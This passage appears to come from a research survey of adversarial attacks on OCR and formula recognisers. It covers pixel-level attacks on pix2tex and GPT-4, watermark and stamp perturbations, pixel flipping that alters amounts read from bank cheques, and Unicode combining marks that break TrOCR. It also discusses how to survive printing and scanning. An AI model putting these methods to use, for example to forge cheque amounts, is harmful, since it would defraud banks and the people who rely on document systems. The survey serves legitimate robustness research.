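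Missing a very small mark can change a formula's meaning. *Enhancing Complex Formula Recognition with Hierarchical Detail-Focused Network* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) shows a recogniser reading $-\frac{1}{2}z^2$ as $\frac{1}{2}z^2$ with no attacker involved. The output looks like a normal formula. Song and Shmatikov steered their attack on English text towards real words to avoid gibberish. An attacker working on formulas has less need to do this, because replacing one digit, letter or sign with another usually gives a well-formed formula.

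Context also repairs less damage in formulas than in prose, since nothing in $3x + 7$ rules out a 1 in place of the 7. Standard formulas are more predictable, and large vision-language models use what they have learned about mathematics, sometimes even when the image contradicts it. Guo, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *OmniHandwritingOCR*, tested 13 systems on handwriting that included maths answers from more than 6,000 student answer sheets. Their reference transcriptions keep the writers' mistakes, but in the examples they show, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL3-78B output corrected versions. A program that marks homework would then give credit for an answer the student never wrote. An attacker might be able to exploit this by making a symbol just unclear enough for the model to guess, but this is untested.

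One wrong token can also cause errors in the tokens after it. In ordinary training the decoder receives the correct preceding tokens, but in use it receives its own output, so after an error it has to continue from a context unlike those it was trained on. Wang and Liu added a second training stage in which the decoder works from its own output and is scored on the whole sequence. Their model handled long formulas better than an earlier one, though it still got worse with length. On a scale where 1 means the rendered output matches the original image, it scored 0.79 at 150 tokens and 0.54 at 200, against 0.43 and 0.17 for the earlier model. These images were clean, so long formulas can be badly misread even without an attack.

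### One formula, many LaTeX strings

The same printed formula can be written in LaTeX in many ways. `x^b_a`, `x^{b}_{a}` and `x_{a}^{b}` all print as $x_a^b$, and `\le` and `\leq` both print as ≤. Wang and Liu call this "polymorphic ambiguity". Developers reduce it by parsing the code into a syntax tree and writing it out again in a standard form, with braces always present and superscripts and subscripts in a fixed order. Some ambiguity remains because LaTeX has a huge number of symbols and extension packages keep adding more.

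Comparing strings can give misleading results. *Image Over Text* (2024) describes a recogniser that correctly transcribed $(x+y)+z=x+(y+z)$ but wrote plain brackets where the reference used `\left(` and `\right)`. Its output had an edit distance of 0.571 (0 is a perfect match) and scored 0.449 out of 1 on BLEU, a machine-translation measure of overlapping word sequences. Another output, which had a "2" in place of a "z" but followed the reference's style, scored better on both measures.

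The same thing happens across whole test sets. *DocTron-Formula* (2025) describes a recogniser with an average edit distance of 0.245 on a set of printed formulas, which would normally mean about a quarter of the characters were wrong. The same recogniser scored 0.985 out of 1 on a measure that compares the rendered formulas instead of their code.

If any change to the output string counts as success, an untargeted attack can succeed just by making the recogniser switch between two spellings of the same formula. For a targeted attack, a test that accepts only one string is too strict, because it rejects other strings that render as exactly the formula the attacker wanted.

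### Altering 15 to 25 pixels

Yoshida and colleagues made 40 images of equations, each 50 pixels high, rather than use existing collections, which ChatGPT might have been trained on. Their attack needs only the LaTeX that pix2tex returns. It doesn't use the recogniser's parameters or estimate a gradient from the output. The budget is an $L_0$ limit of 15, 20 or 25 altered pixels per image.

The attack first finds a rectangular box around every character. Within each box, it thins the strokes to lines one pixel wide (skeletonisation). It then lists the pixels in order from top to bottom and left to right. A search procedure picks pixels from this list and alters them. After each attempt, pix2tex reads the new image, and the attack compares the resulting LaTeX with pix2tex's output for the clean image. If the two strings are less similar than in the best attempt so far, the new image replaces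 the old one.

The search is narrowed to the skeleton because most of a formula image is blank. Suppose an image has 15,000 pixels, 600 of them in the skeleton. Twenty pixels picked at random from the whole image would include fewer than one skeleton pixel on average. Searching only the skeleton would also cut the number of possible 20-pixel sets by a factor of about $10^{28}$.

Yoshida and colleagues compared three search areas. An attack counted as a success if the similarity between the two outputs fell below 1.

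| Search area | Success with 15 / 20 / 25 pixels | Average similarity with 15 / 20 / 25 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 83% / 83% / 80% | 0.91 / 0.90 / 0.92 |
| Character boxes | 88% / 98% / 98% | 0.80 / 0.77 / 0.74 |
| Skeleton | 95% / 98% / 98% | 0.81 / 0.82 / 0.80 |

Searching near the ink clearly helped, but the evidence that thinning the strokes helped is much weaker. With a budget of 15 pixels, the skeleton method succeeded on 38 of the 40 images (95%) and the plain boxes on 35 (88%), a difference of only three images. With 20 or 25 pixels, both methods succeeded on 39. The plain boxes also changed the output more at every budget, as measured by the similarity score. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from leaving out the blank background.

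Yoshida and colleagues also report the share of characters that stayed the same. The skeleton did best on this measure, with 30% to 38% unchanged. But even the whole-image search left only 52% to 56% unchanged, although its similarity scores were around 0.9. This is probably because they compared the strings position by position, so that one extra character near the start shifts everything after it. Compared this way, `x^2+1` and `x^{2}+1` match only in their first two characters.

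The changes to each pixel were probably faint. Yoshida and colleagues report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the altered image is closer to the original. For the skeleton attack with 20 pixels, it was about 56 decibels. They don't give the width of the images or how much each pixel changed, but in an image 300 pixels wide, 56 decibels would mean a change of about 11 grey levels out of 255 to each altered pixel. Turning 20 pixels from black to white in the same image would give only about 29 decibels. For the whole-image search with 15 pixels, the reported average PSNR is infinite, which can only happen if at least one image was identical to the original after the attack. The search may have tried to brighten pixels that were already white.

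In a separate comparison on the skeleton, random search lowered the average similarity at least as much as two more sophisticated methods. It reached 0.79 with 15 pixels and 0.75 with 25. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that learns which directions look promising, reached 0.81 and 0.80, and TPE, which builds a statistical model of good and bad choices, reached 0.79 and 0.78. Random search was also slightly faster, taking 132 seconds, compared with 139 for CMA-ES and 148 for TPE. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that random search explores more widely and avoids getting stuck in local optima. Another possible reason is that the LaTeX often doesn't change until some token flips, so the other two methods have little to learn from.

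The skeleton's similarity scores in the comparison of search areas are identical to those of CMA-ES in the comparison of methods, so Yoshida and colleagues probably compared the areas using CMA-ES, the weakest of the three methods. A better search might change the ranking of boxes and skeleton. An attacker with access to gradients could probably do more. Pix2tex is open source, so an attacker could directly apply the loss that Beerens and Higham used on TrOCR, including to make the model output a chosen wrong formula. Yoshida and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks.

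### What the success rate counts

The similarity score is the cosine between two TF-IDF vectors, a method from text search. Each string becomes a list of numbers, one per token:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\sum_t u_t v_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t u_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t v_t^2}}, \qquad u_t = n_t\, w_t.$$

Here $n_t$ is how often token $t$ occurs in the first string, and $w_t$ is a weight that is larger for tokens that occur in fewer texts. The vector $v$ describes the second string in the same way. A cosine of 1 means the two strings contain the same tokens in the same proportions. Token order doesn't affect the cosine.

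Yoshida and colleagues don't explain how they split the LaTeX into tokens, and the result depends heavily on this. The table below assumes that each LaTeX command and each other character is one token, and that all tokens have equal weight.

| Clean output | Output after the attack | Has the meaning changed? | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| `\frac{a}{b}` | `\frac{b}{a}` | yes | 1.00 |
| `2^3` | `3^2` | yes | 1.00 |
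| `-\frac{1}{2}z^{2}` | `\frac{1}{2}z^{2}` | yes | 0.98 |
| `x^2` | `x^{2}` | no | 0.77 |

An attack that swapped the numerator and denominator would count as a failure, while one that only added a harmless pair of braces would count as a success. The braces would even lower the score below the average after the skeleton attack. Counting pairs of neighbouring tokens would catch `3^2` in place of `2^3`, but it would still penalise the braces and miss the swapped fraction, because both versions of the fraction contain the same pairs. A tokeniser designed for prose might drop punctuation and single letters, and then losing the minus sign would not affect the score.

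The rate of 95% to 98% shows that pix2tex's output is unstable when a few pixels change, but not how often it misread the formula. Yoshida and colleagues mention allowing for several hundred valid LaTeX variants of their 40 formulas, but their attack procedure compares only the clean and altered outputs, and they don't explain how the variants affected the scores. Because the reference is pix2tex's own output for the clean image, an attack would also count as a success if pix2tex misread the clean image and read the altered one correctly.

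There is also no control that alters 20 pixels at random, just once, to measure how much the search for the most damaging pixels contributes.

The test on ChatGPT is more informative because people judged whether the meaning had changed. Yoshida and colleagues uploaded images optimised against pix2tex to the web version of ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-4. The meaning was wrong for 70% of the attacked images and 28% of the clean ones. If they used all 40 images, those rates correspond to 28 and 11 errors, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The attack therefore accounts for at most 42 percentage points of the error rate, and less if random changes to the same number of pixels would also have caused some errors. They don't report whether the judges knew which images had been altered.

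Cosine similarity also tracked meaning poorly in this test. It averaged 0.99 on the clean images, even though more than a quarter of the transcriptions had the wrong meaning, and fell only to 0.92 on the attacked images.

GPT-4 is an old model, so these error rates don't carry over to current ones. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that teachers could use such images in problem sheets to stop students from having ChatGPT read them. An untargeted attack is enough for this purpose, since any misreading hinders the student. A student could still type the formula by hand.

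### Comparing the printed formulas

An alternative is to typeset both pieces of LaTeX and compare the images. Comparing them pixel by pixel doesn't work well, because one missing symbol shifts everything to its right. *Image Over Text* introduced character detection matching (CDM), which compares the images symbol by symbol.

CDM begins by splitting each piece of LaTeX into tokens and typesetting each token in its own colour. The colours allow a program to find the rectangle that each symbol occupies. The program then pairs the symbols of the two formulas so that the total cost of all the pairs is as low as possible. The cost of a single pair is

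$$L = W_t L_t + W_p L_p + W_o L_o.$$

The token cost $L_t$ is 0 if the tokens are identical, 0.05 if they differ but look the same when printed, like `(` and `\left(`, and 1 otherwise. $L_p$ is the distance between the two rectangles, and $L_o$ is the difference between the tokens' positions in the LaTeX code. The three values of $W$ are the weights of these terms.

Next, the program discards pairs whose tokens don't match, along with pairs in the wrong position. To find the latter, it looks for a shift and rescaling that carries as many symbols as possible from one image onto their partners in the other, and repeats this several times to allow for formulas that break over more than one line. Pairs that never fit are treated as errors. For $2^3$ and $3^2$, the pairing step may match the 2 with the 2 and the 3 with the 3, and the position check is there to reject this. The final score is

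$$\text{CDM} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of pairs left, $FP$ is the number of symbols in the output without a valid partner, and $FN$ is the number of such symbols in the true formula. The score is 1 if everything matches.

An attack can cause a serious error and still leave the CDM score just below 1. The formula $-\frac{1}{2}z^2$ has six symbols, counting the fraction bar. If the recogniser drops the minus sign, five symbols match and one doesn't, so CDM is 10/11, or 0.91. *Image Over Text* therefore also reports the share of formulas with a CDM of exactly 1. An attack study could likewise count a success only if the recogniser's output scores 1 against the true formula before the attack and less than 1 after it. This would exclude most harmless rewrites, as well as formulas that the recogniser already misread.

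On a test set of 23,757 formulas, pix2tex's output matched the reference string exactly for 12.4%, while 29.1% had a CDM of 1. Exact matching would therefore count more than half of its correct answers as wrong. Its average CDM was 0.96 on simple printed formulas but only 0.25 on handwritten ones. Results from 40 equation images may therefore depend heavily on which equations they show, and Yoshida and colleagues don't report how accurately pix2tex read theirs before the attack.

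CDM assigns 0 to any output it cannot typeset, so an attack that removes a single closing brace looks like a complete misreading. Even without an attack, Pix2tex produced LaTeX with rendering or syntax errors for 13.8% of the formulas in that test set. CDM can also confuse symbols that differ only in style, such as an ordinary and a Gothic letter.

Human evaluations of CDM have had mixed results. In *Image Over Text*, annotators saw the BLEU and CDM scores for each of 1,008 pix2tex outputs without knowing which was which. They preferred CDM for 64% of the outputs, found both scores good for 32%, and preferred BLEU for 3%. In *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs* (Horn and Keuper, 2025), 30 people rated 250 pairs of formulas from 0 to 10. CDM's correlation with the average human rating was only 0.34, compared with about 0 for the usual text measures and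 0.78 for a language model acting as judge.

These results are compatible. The annotators in the first study only had to prefer CDM to BLEU, which is an easy test to pass. Horn and Keuper excluded pairs to which both CDM and the language model gave a perfect score, which left the difficult cases, where correlations tend to be lower. These cases also matter most for an attack that changes a single sign. Horn and Keuper found that CDM sometimes gives a perfect score despite an error in a superscript or subscript, and that it treats all wrong symbols as equally serious.

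People don't always agree about such errors either. Three raters scored one fraction with a misread numerator 1, 3 and 9 out of 10, while its CDM score was 0.93. On this evidence, a language model assesses meaning better than CDM does, but Horn and Keuper note that it occasionally gives lower scores to formulas that print identically. For a set of 40 images, having several people check every formula would take little work and avoid most of these problems.

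### Handwritten formulas

Nobody appears to have published an attack on handwritten formula recognisers, including those trained on CROHME. The closest evidence comes from non-adversarial studies of ordinary errors, noise and photographs.

CROHME is a fairly clean test. According to *ICAL* (2024), it contains 8,836 formulas for training and three test sets of about 1,000 each, all stored as recorded pen strokes that researchers convert into images. *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Writer Adaptation for Real-World Handwritten Mathematical Expression Recognition* (Silva, Marqueses and Ilao, 2026) describes these images as purely black and white, with strokes of uniform thickness. It cites accuracies of about 62% to 64% for a compact recogniser called MFH-CoMER and an average of 79.7% for Uni-MuMER, a fine-tuned vision-language model. A formula counts as correct only if all of it is right, so Uni-MuMER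 gets about one formula in five wrong even without an attack.

Most of these failures may involve only a few characters. Silva and colleagues cite another recogniser that had a CER of 5.56% on MathWriting, a different handwriting collection, but got only 60.4% of the formulas completely right. An attacker needs to add only one more error to spoil a formula.

Converting images to black and white could make faint attacks harder. Silva and colleagues do this with Otsu's method, which chooses the brightness threshold that best separates dark pixels from light ones. A change of 11 grey levels would disappear unless it pushed a pixel across the threshold. The pixels close enough to the threshold are mostly at the blurred edges of strokes, so an attacker would have to change those or make larger changes that people could see. The threshold depends on the whole image, so an attacker might also try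 to shift it.

Silva and colleagues point out that photographs of paper cause problems for MFH-CoMER because it was trained only on digital images, and photographs have blur and varying stroke widths even after conversion to black and white. Retraining the model on a few samples from individual writers improved recognition for four of the five sets of handwriting they tested, but the results were less consistent for writing on paper than for digital writing.

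Adding more handwriting to the training data doesn't always help. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Qwen3-VL for Handwritten Mathematical Expression Recognition* describes 2,000 extra expressions, handwritten to make a recogniser more robust to different styles. The model trained only on the original CROHME data did slightly better on the CROHME test than the one trained with the extra expressions. But the test contains the same kind of clean images as the original data, so it might not show a gain in robustness to other conditions.

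HME100K would be a more realistic collection for studying attacks. *ICAL* describes 74,502 training images and 24,607 test images from tens of thousands of writers, with blur, varying colours and complex backgrounds. Guo and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply on complex formulas with several lines. Their hardest student samples average 489 characters of LaTeX and 13 lines. Some of this decline follows from how they graded difficulty, which was partly by how badly GPT-4o read each sample, but the hard samples also contain more lines and more LaTeX commands than the easy ones.

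Other studies measure whether a model solves a maths problem shown as an image. This is only indirect evidence about transcription, because a model can misread a symbol and still reach the right answer, or read everything correctly and make a mistake in the algebra. *VisTIRA* (2026) describes a test on 5,000 typeset problems with random combinations of blur, noise, JPEG compression, brightness changes, tinted paper and slight rotation. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 73.94% to 72.65%, while that of the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 58.77% to 59.26%. *VisTIRA* attributes the smaller model's result to its limited ability to read formulas, which restricts its accuracy even on clean images. The rise of half a percentage point could also be due to chance.

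Real photographs made a bigger difference in *MathReal* (2025), which compared photographed problems with clean versions. Llama-4-Maverick scored 12.0 percentage points higher on the clean images, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 11.8 points higher. Rotation hurt some models badly but hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and *MathReal* attributes their robustness to training on rotated images. The small losses in *VisTIRA* don't show that these models would resist an attack, because random noise isn't aimed at the pixels that matter most. Yoshida and colleagues altered at most 25 pixels per image, far fewer than blur or compression would affect.

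## Hiding the change on a white page

Yoshida and colleagues kept their attack near the ink because changing blank paper rarely affected pix2tex's output. People also notice changes most easily on blank paper. In a photograph of grass or brick, neighbouring pixels already differ, so small changes blend in. On a white page the neighbouring pixels are identical, and light grey specks between the letters look like dirt.

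The type of limit placed on pixel changes affects how dirty the page looks. In *FAWA*, Chen, Sun and Xu (2020) attacked images of single words. In the Georgia font, the root-mean-square change was about 13 grey levels out of 255 under an $L_\infty$ limit and about 5 under an $L_2$ limit. Each step of the $L_\infty$ attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so it changes background pixels that hardly affect the output as much as any others, while an $L_2$ step changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient and barely alters those pixels. The $L_2$ attack was slower, taking 43 steps on average instead of 11.

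Many OCR systems, like OCRopus, also convert the page to pure black and white before reading it. With a cutoff of 128, this erases even a change of 51 grey levels, a fifth of the full range. A white pixel darkened from 255 to 204 becomes white again, and a black pixel lightened from 0 to 51 becomes black again. Larger steps don't solve the problem. Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* that gradient attacks change nearly all pixels, so steps large enough to flip one pixel would flip a great many.

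### Watermarks

A reader who sees "DRAFT" in grey across a contract doesn't wonder why the paper is grey there. Two attacks from 2020 use this by changing pixels only inside a watermark. The earlier one, in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, by Lu Chen and Wei Xu, lowers the CTC loss of a target string $y'$ in small steps:

$$g_{i+1} = \mu\, g_i + \frac{\nabla_x L_{\text{CTC}}(x_i, y')}{\|\nabla_x L_{\text{CTC}}(x_i, y')\|}, \qquad x_{i+1} = x_i - \alpha\, \Omega \odot \operatorname{sign}(g_{i+1}).$$

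The mask $\Omega$ is 1 inside the watermark and 0 outside. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two images pixel by pixel, so the attack changes nothing outside the watermark. The running total $g$ adds earlier gradients, weighted by $\mu$, to the current one, which keeps the search from changing direction at every step. No pixel may change by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Chen and Xu attacked a Chinese CTC recogniser that distinguishes 5,989 characters. They chose 158 sentences that stay grammatical when one character is replaced with a similar-looking antonym. In one example, the recogniser reads "drive on the left" as "drive on the right". They tried several versions of the mask and fed the same images to Tesseract.

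| Version | Pixels it may change | Chosen text from the attacked model | Chosen text from Tesseract | Any change in Tesseract's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | the whole line | 92.4% | 19.6% | 84.2% |
| Watermark | inside the mark | 60.8% | 19.0% | 88.0% |
| Darkening only | inside the mark, never lighter | 52.5% | 19.6% | 88.6% |
| Existing watermark | inside a grey mark placed beforehand | 55.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
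| Letter edges | the letters, thickened by about a pixel | 87.3% | 19.6% | 83.5% |

Confining the attack to a watermark reduced the number of successes by about a third. Chen and Xu attribute this mainly to their fixed design, which put the same mark in the centre of every line, whether or not the target character was there. The version that follows the letters lost few successes, and its changes look like slightly blotchy printing.

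As a control, they also tested a plain watermark with no attack in it, which changed their recogniser's output for 37.9% of the images and Tesseract's for 17.1%. Ordinary watermarks therefore cause many errors, but far fewer than the optimised ones, and they would hardly ever produce the chosen antonym.

FAWA, short for "fast adversarial watermark attack", first runs an unconstrained attack on the line of text to find where to put the watermark. It marks the pixels that changed, removes isolated specks and takes the largest region left, which normally lies over the letters that have to change. It then places a watermark large enough to cover this region and optimises the pixels inside. To keep the text readable, it puts the initial grey only between the letters.

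Chen and colleagues tested FAWA on Calamari, the line reader that Conti and colleagues later backdoored. They used 1,092 images of words, 1,479 of sentences and 97 of paragraphs, in five fonts, and Calamari read all of them correctly before the attack. Some targets differed from the original word by one letter. Others were random dictionary words of the same length, such as "amazon" for "tennis". The attack always produced the target text, with or without the watermark. For single-letter changes, the watermark reduced the number of steps by 78% on average and the mean squared error by 60%.

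The grey background explains much of this, because it reduces the contrast of the letters. The attack needed a mean squared error of 55.8 on white, 25.0 on a watermark and 15.5 on an evenly grey background to turn the "a" in "parts" into an "o". The attack has to erase part of the "a" as well as draw an "o", and both are easier when ink and paper are closer in brightness.

The 60% reduction almost certainly leaves out the watermark itself, which starts about 81 grey levels darker than the paper. If the watermark covered only a tenth of the image, it would add more than 650 to the mean squared error, while the reported values for single letters lie between 0.7 and 44. The watermark attack therefore changes the page much more than the unconstrained one, but in a way that people expect. The step counts also appear to leave out the unconstrained attack that FAWA runs first to position the watermark,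 so the whole procedure may not be faster.

When Chen and colleagues moved the mark about 10 pixels to the right, so that it no longer covered the target letter, success fell to between 36% and 45% in four fonts and 83% in the thin font Courier. The attack also needed 34 times as many steps. It still sometimes worked without touching the letter, which confirms that the recogniser uses neighbouring slices. The drop in success supports Chen and Xu's explanation for their lower success rate, although the two papers also differ in language and model.

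A watermark can be in colour too. OCR systems usually convert colours to grey with a fixed formula:

$$\text{grey} = 0.299\,R + 0.587\,G + 0.114\,B.$$

The attacker can set red to 255 and blue to 0 and then solve for green. The initial grey of 174, for example, becomes an orange with a green value of about 166. The recogniser receives the same grey as before, but black text is easier for people to read on orange than on grey. In one demonstration, several coloured marks turn a favourable film review into a hostile one. Chen and colleagues added harmless marks elsewhere in the paragraph so that the altered words would not stand out.

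The same method can also correct recognition errors. With the correct text as the target, tiny changes inside an ordinary watermark brought Calamari's accuracy back to 100%, from 6.6% in Courier and between 53% and 77% in the other fonts.

Neither paper reports asking people whether they noticed anything, so "natural to human eyes" is the researchers' judgement. Neither tested printed pages. Converting the image to black and white with a cutoff of 128 would remove most of FAWA's mark, since only pixels darkened by nearly the full budget would fall below the cutoff. *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* (2026) later attacked models that interpret whole documents, also confining its changes to watermark strokes.

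### Flipping single pixels

On a page that is already pure black and white, an attacker can only turn black pixels white or white pixels black. Balkanski and colleagues choose these pixels using the reader's confidence in the correct text. For each pixel $p$ they compute a gain,

$$\text{gain}(p) = F_y(x') - F_y(x' \oplus p),$$

where $F_y$ is the confidence in the correct text $y$ and $x' \oplus p$ is the current image with pixel $p$ flipped. The simplest version tries every pixel, flips the one with the largest gain and starts again until the output changes. This needs few flips, but many of them are easy to see, such as a black dot in the middle of white paper. It also needs a huge number of queries. The handwritten amounts in one of their tests had about 50,000 pixels each, so every single flip would take 50,000 queries.

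Their full method, SCAR, usually considers only pixels on the border between black and white, where a flip makes the edge of a stroke slightly rougher. It first tries the neighbours of the last flipped pixel and any pixels that had a large gain in the previous round. If one of them lowers the confidence by at least 0.1, SCAR flips it without testing the rest. In total, it can flip at most a fifth of the average number of ink pixels per character. For a number plate with six characters and 1,200 ink pixels, the limit is 40 flips.

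The simplest version of the attack fooled a classifier of handwritten digits on 80% of the images by flipping at most 7 of the 784 pixels, and SCAR came close with far fewer queries. Balkanski and colleagues also attacked Tesseract with 100 printed four-letter words. They counted an attack as successful only if Tesseract output a different English word, so reading "one" as "oe" would not qualify. Flipping one pixel was enough for about half of the words.

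In the word "idle", which took five flips, most single flips made Tesseract more confident in the correct reading, so flipping arbitrary pixels would not have had the same effect. SCAR failed on some words, probably because no other dictionary word differs from them by only one letter. Another method, which adds random noise until the reading changes and then undoes the unnecessary flips, succeeded more often on Tesseract.

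Readers of black-and-white images don't have to be this fragile. Balkanski and colleagues proved that, for images of $d$ pixels and $m$ classes, a linear classifier exists in which every class contains at least one image that withstands

$$\frac{d}{4} - \frac{\sqrt{2d \ln m}}{2}$$

flips. For ten classes and 784 pixels, that is 165 flips. The proof uses random weights and covers only the most robust image in each class, so it doesn't provide a usable digit reader. It does rule out a guarantee that a few flips will always suffice, whatever the classifier.

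Cheques are a harder target because the amount appears twice, in figures and in words. Separate models read the two, and the system flags the cheque if their readings disagree. The attacker therefore has to make both models output the same wrong amount with enough confidence. Each model reports only its few most likely readings, so on an unaltered cheque the two lists may share no wrong amount for the attacker to target.

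Balkanski and colleagues therefore begin with an untargeted attack on each model, which lowers its confidence in the true amount and reveals other amounts it might read. For each wrong amount, they take the lower of the two models' confidences, and they choose the amount for which this is highest. They then run an attack on each model targeting that amount. They tested this on software licensed from companies that supply cheque processing to most of the major US banks, and it worked on 19 of 111 cheques (17.1%). In one example, both models read a cheque for \$401 as \$701 with at least 80% confidence.

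In about three quarters of the successful attacks, both models gave the wrong amount a confidence of at least 50%. These attacks flipped an average of 12 pixels in the figures and 15 in the words, on images about 1,000 pixels wide. They took 1,615 queries for the figures and 8,757 for the words. A bank would probably notice 10,000 submissions of the same cheque, so a criminal would need a private copy of the software that also returns confidence scores. The procedure also picks whichever wrong amount is easiest to reach, which is of little use to a thief if that amount is lower than the true one.

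Bayram and Barner (2022), in *A Black-Box Attack on Optical Character Recognition Systems*, flip pixels in both the background and the characters. According to *A review of adversarial examples for optical character recognition*, their method tests pixels one at a time and ranks background and character pixels separately by how much they harm the classifier. It then flips the most damaging pixel from each list together. One flip adds ink and the other removes it, so the total amount of ink and the character's overall thickness stay the same.

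Testing every pixel of a 28-by-28 image would take 784 queries. This method's budget counts pairs of pixels, so a budget of 10 means 20 flipped pixels, which matters when comparing it with SCAR. Bayram and Barner tested three classifiers on two sets of images. These classifiers assign one label to a whole image, so the results are weaker evidence about line readers than the tests on Tesseract and cheques.

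Balkanski and colleagues call their changes to cheques unnoticeable but don't report testing this with viewers. They also didn't print the cheques. They suggest that a fraudster could avoid printing and photographing a cheque by feeding the altered file directly to a banking app in place of the phone's camera image, which they describe as easy on Android. Bayram and Barner's abstract doesn't mention viewers or printing.

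### Stamps

Official documents in many Asian countries carry stamps to show that they are genuine. Chen and Xu compare these stamps with watermarks, since people are used to both. A stamp can be darker and more colourful than a watermark without looking odd, and it may overlap the text.

*Counterfeit Answers* (2025), a paper on forging answers from models that answer questions about documents, cites an attack of this kind, *Position-Aware Stamp-Like Adversarial Attack for Document Classification*. The cited paper appeared in September 2025 at ICDAR, the main conference on document analysis. As the title indicates, the attack targets a model that classifies documents, for example as invoices or letters, and the stamp's position matters.

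A document classifier gives one label to the whole page, so in principle the stamp could change that label from an empty corner. To change how a digit is read, it would probably have to cover that digit, as FAWA's watermark does. Success against a classifier would therefore not show that a stamp can change how an amount is read. The citation gives no results, so it doesn't show whether people noticed the stamp or whether it still worked after printing.

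### Accents that change the pixels

An attacker who writes the text but doesn't control the image made from it can still choose characters, though not individual pixels. Unicode contains combining marks, which attach an accent, dot or stroke to the character before them, even where no language uses that combination. Any program that displays the text draws these marks too, so they appear in the image, unlike invisible characters, which rendering removes.

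In *When Vision Fails*, Nicholas Boucher and colleagues search for harmful marks with differential evolution, a method that imitates natural selection and needs no gradients. They start with 32 random candidates, each a list of marks and where to insert them. In every round, the search mixes each candidate with others to make a new one, which replaces the original if it does more damage to the model's output. Ten rounds take roughly 350 queries, far fewer than an attack on a cheque needs.

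The search chose from 73 marks that the Arial Unicode font can render. With five marks, TrOCR's transcription differed from the text by an average of 12 character edits, so some errors probably went beyond the marked letters. Two marks were enough to lower the accuracy of the toxic-comment classifier that takes TrOCR's output to below 50%, worse than guessing. A German–English translator that works directly on images of text, without OCR, was affected about as much as the English–French translator that takes TrOCR's output. Five marks lowered the German–English translator's score from 57.9 to 24.5.

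Boucher and colleagues did test people, recruiting 200 Americans online and keeping 194 after removing six poor responses. Participants retyped short sentences without the marks, and 93.3% to 97.9% got a given sentence right. Most mistakes were similar words, such as "tube" for "tub". Participants also judged whether 12 sentences were toxic. On the six that the classifier had got wrong, 93.8% to 99.0% answered correctly.

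This measures whether people can read the text, not whether they notice the marks. The instructions for the retyping task showed participants a sentence with odd accents and asked them to leave such marks out, so they knew to expect them. Boucher and colleagues describe the visual effect as noticeable. They report no results for the same sentences without marks, so it is unclear how many of the mistakes the marks caused. The lowest score, 80.4%, was for judging "this band sucks anyways", where people may have disagreed about what counts as toxic.

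The paper suggests that a legal team that has to hand over documents could add combining marks before printing them, so that the other side's OCR produces unsearchable text. Boucher and colleagues did not try this. The attack would get around their recommended defence, which deletes combining marks from the text before rendering it, because a printed page has no Unicode characters to delete.

### Printing and scanning

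Printing and scanning change an image in several ways. A black-and-white laser printer has no grey toner, so it renders light grey as scattered black dots. The scanner blurs these dots and measures brightness on its own pixel grid, which doesn't line up with the original image's grid. Many systems then convert the result to black and white.

A single flipped pixel may be lost when the printed page is sampled on the scanner's pixel grid. Suppose the printer reproduces one black pixel on white paper perfectly, and the scanner uses the same resolution but is offset by half a pixel in both directions. The black pixel now covers a quarter of each of four scanner pixels. Each gets a value of about 191, so with a cutoff of 128 all four become white. SCAR flips pixels at the edges of strokes, where neighbouring ink can bring a scanner pixel below the cutoff, so only some of the flips would be preserved,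 depending on the offset. An accent is several pixels wide and fully black, so it should scan about as well as a full stop.

An attacker can prepare for such distortions by simulating them. Instead of lowering the loss for one exact image, they lower its average over $n$ distorted versions:

$$\min_{x'} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} L(T_j(x'), y') \quad \text{with } D(x, x') \le \varepsilon,$$

where each $T_j$ is a different simulated distortion, such as a small shift, blur or change of scale. The result has to work under many conditions, so it usually needs larger changes. Song and Shmatikov's one successful printout, optimised to survive rescaling, needed a change that was plainly visible.

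Chen and Xu tested their watermarks against digital distortions that resemble parts of this process. After strong JPEG compression, the share of images that produced the chosen text fell from 92.4% to 38.6% for the unconstrained attack, but only from 60.8% to 46.2% for the watermark. The version that follows the letters had the highest rate after compression, 56.3%. Averaging each pixel with its neighbours in a 2-by-2 block left all three between 44% and 49%. Concentrating the change in a small area seems to make it more durable as well as less suspicious. But these distortions leave the image on its original pixel grid and involve no toner or paper, so the rates on a real printout could be much lower.

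## Attacks by someone who sees only the output

Outsiders can't compute gradients for a commercial OCR service because the company keeps the model's parameters private. Many services also withhold the confidence scores that the attack on cheques relied on, so an attacker who uploads an image gets back only text.

### Scores, labels and strings

Confidence scores are the most useful feedback an attacker can get without seeing inside the model, because they can change before the output does. Balkanski and colleagues used them to guide their pixel flips.

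Other models return only a label, which stays the same until the image has changed enough. Decision-based attacks use only these labels, measuring how much the image must change before the label does. Suppose adding a certain pattern to a photograph of a cat changes the label at a strength of 32 grey levels but not at 16. The attacker tries 24, then 20 or 28, and soon knows the strength at which the label changes. They then look for a pattern that changes it at a lower strength.

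A model that reads pages may return only the decoded string. Sun and colleagues consider this even less informative than a label, which comes from a known, finite list. But a string is more informative in one way, because it can be partly wrong and the attacker can see how much of it has changed.

The string still provides no gradient. Inside the model, the probability of each token varies smoothly with the pixels, but the output contains only the token that the decoder picked. Suppose a small change to the image lowers the probability of "1" from 0.90 to 0.70 and raises that of "9" from 0.06 to 0.25. The attacker is much closer to changing the output, but the model still outputs "1". The string stays constant over small regions of pixel values and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Rounding the pixels and compressing the image also hide small changes.

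Success is also harder to define when the output is a string. For a photograph of a cat, any label other than "cat" is an error, but a page transcription can lose a comma, contain a wrong amount or repeat one paragraph fifty times, and the researcher has to decide which of these count as success. A decision-based attack can treat any change in the string as a new label, but it may then stop as soon as a comma disappears.

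### The attack on DeepSeek-OCR

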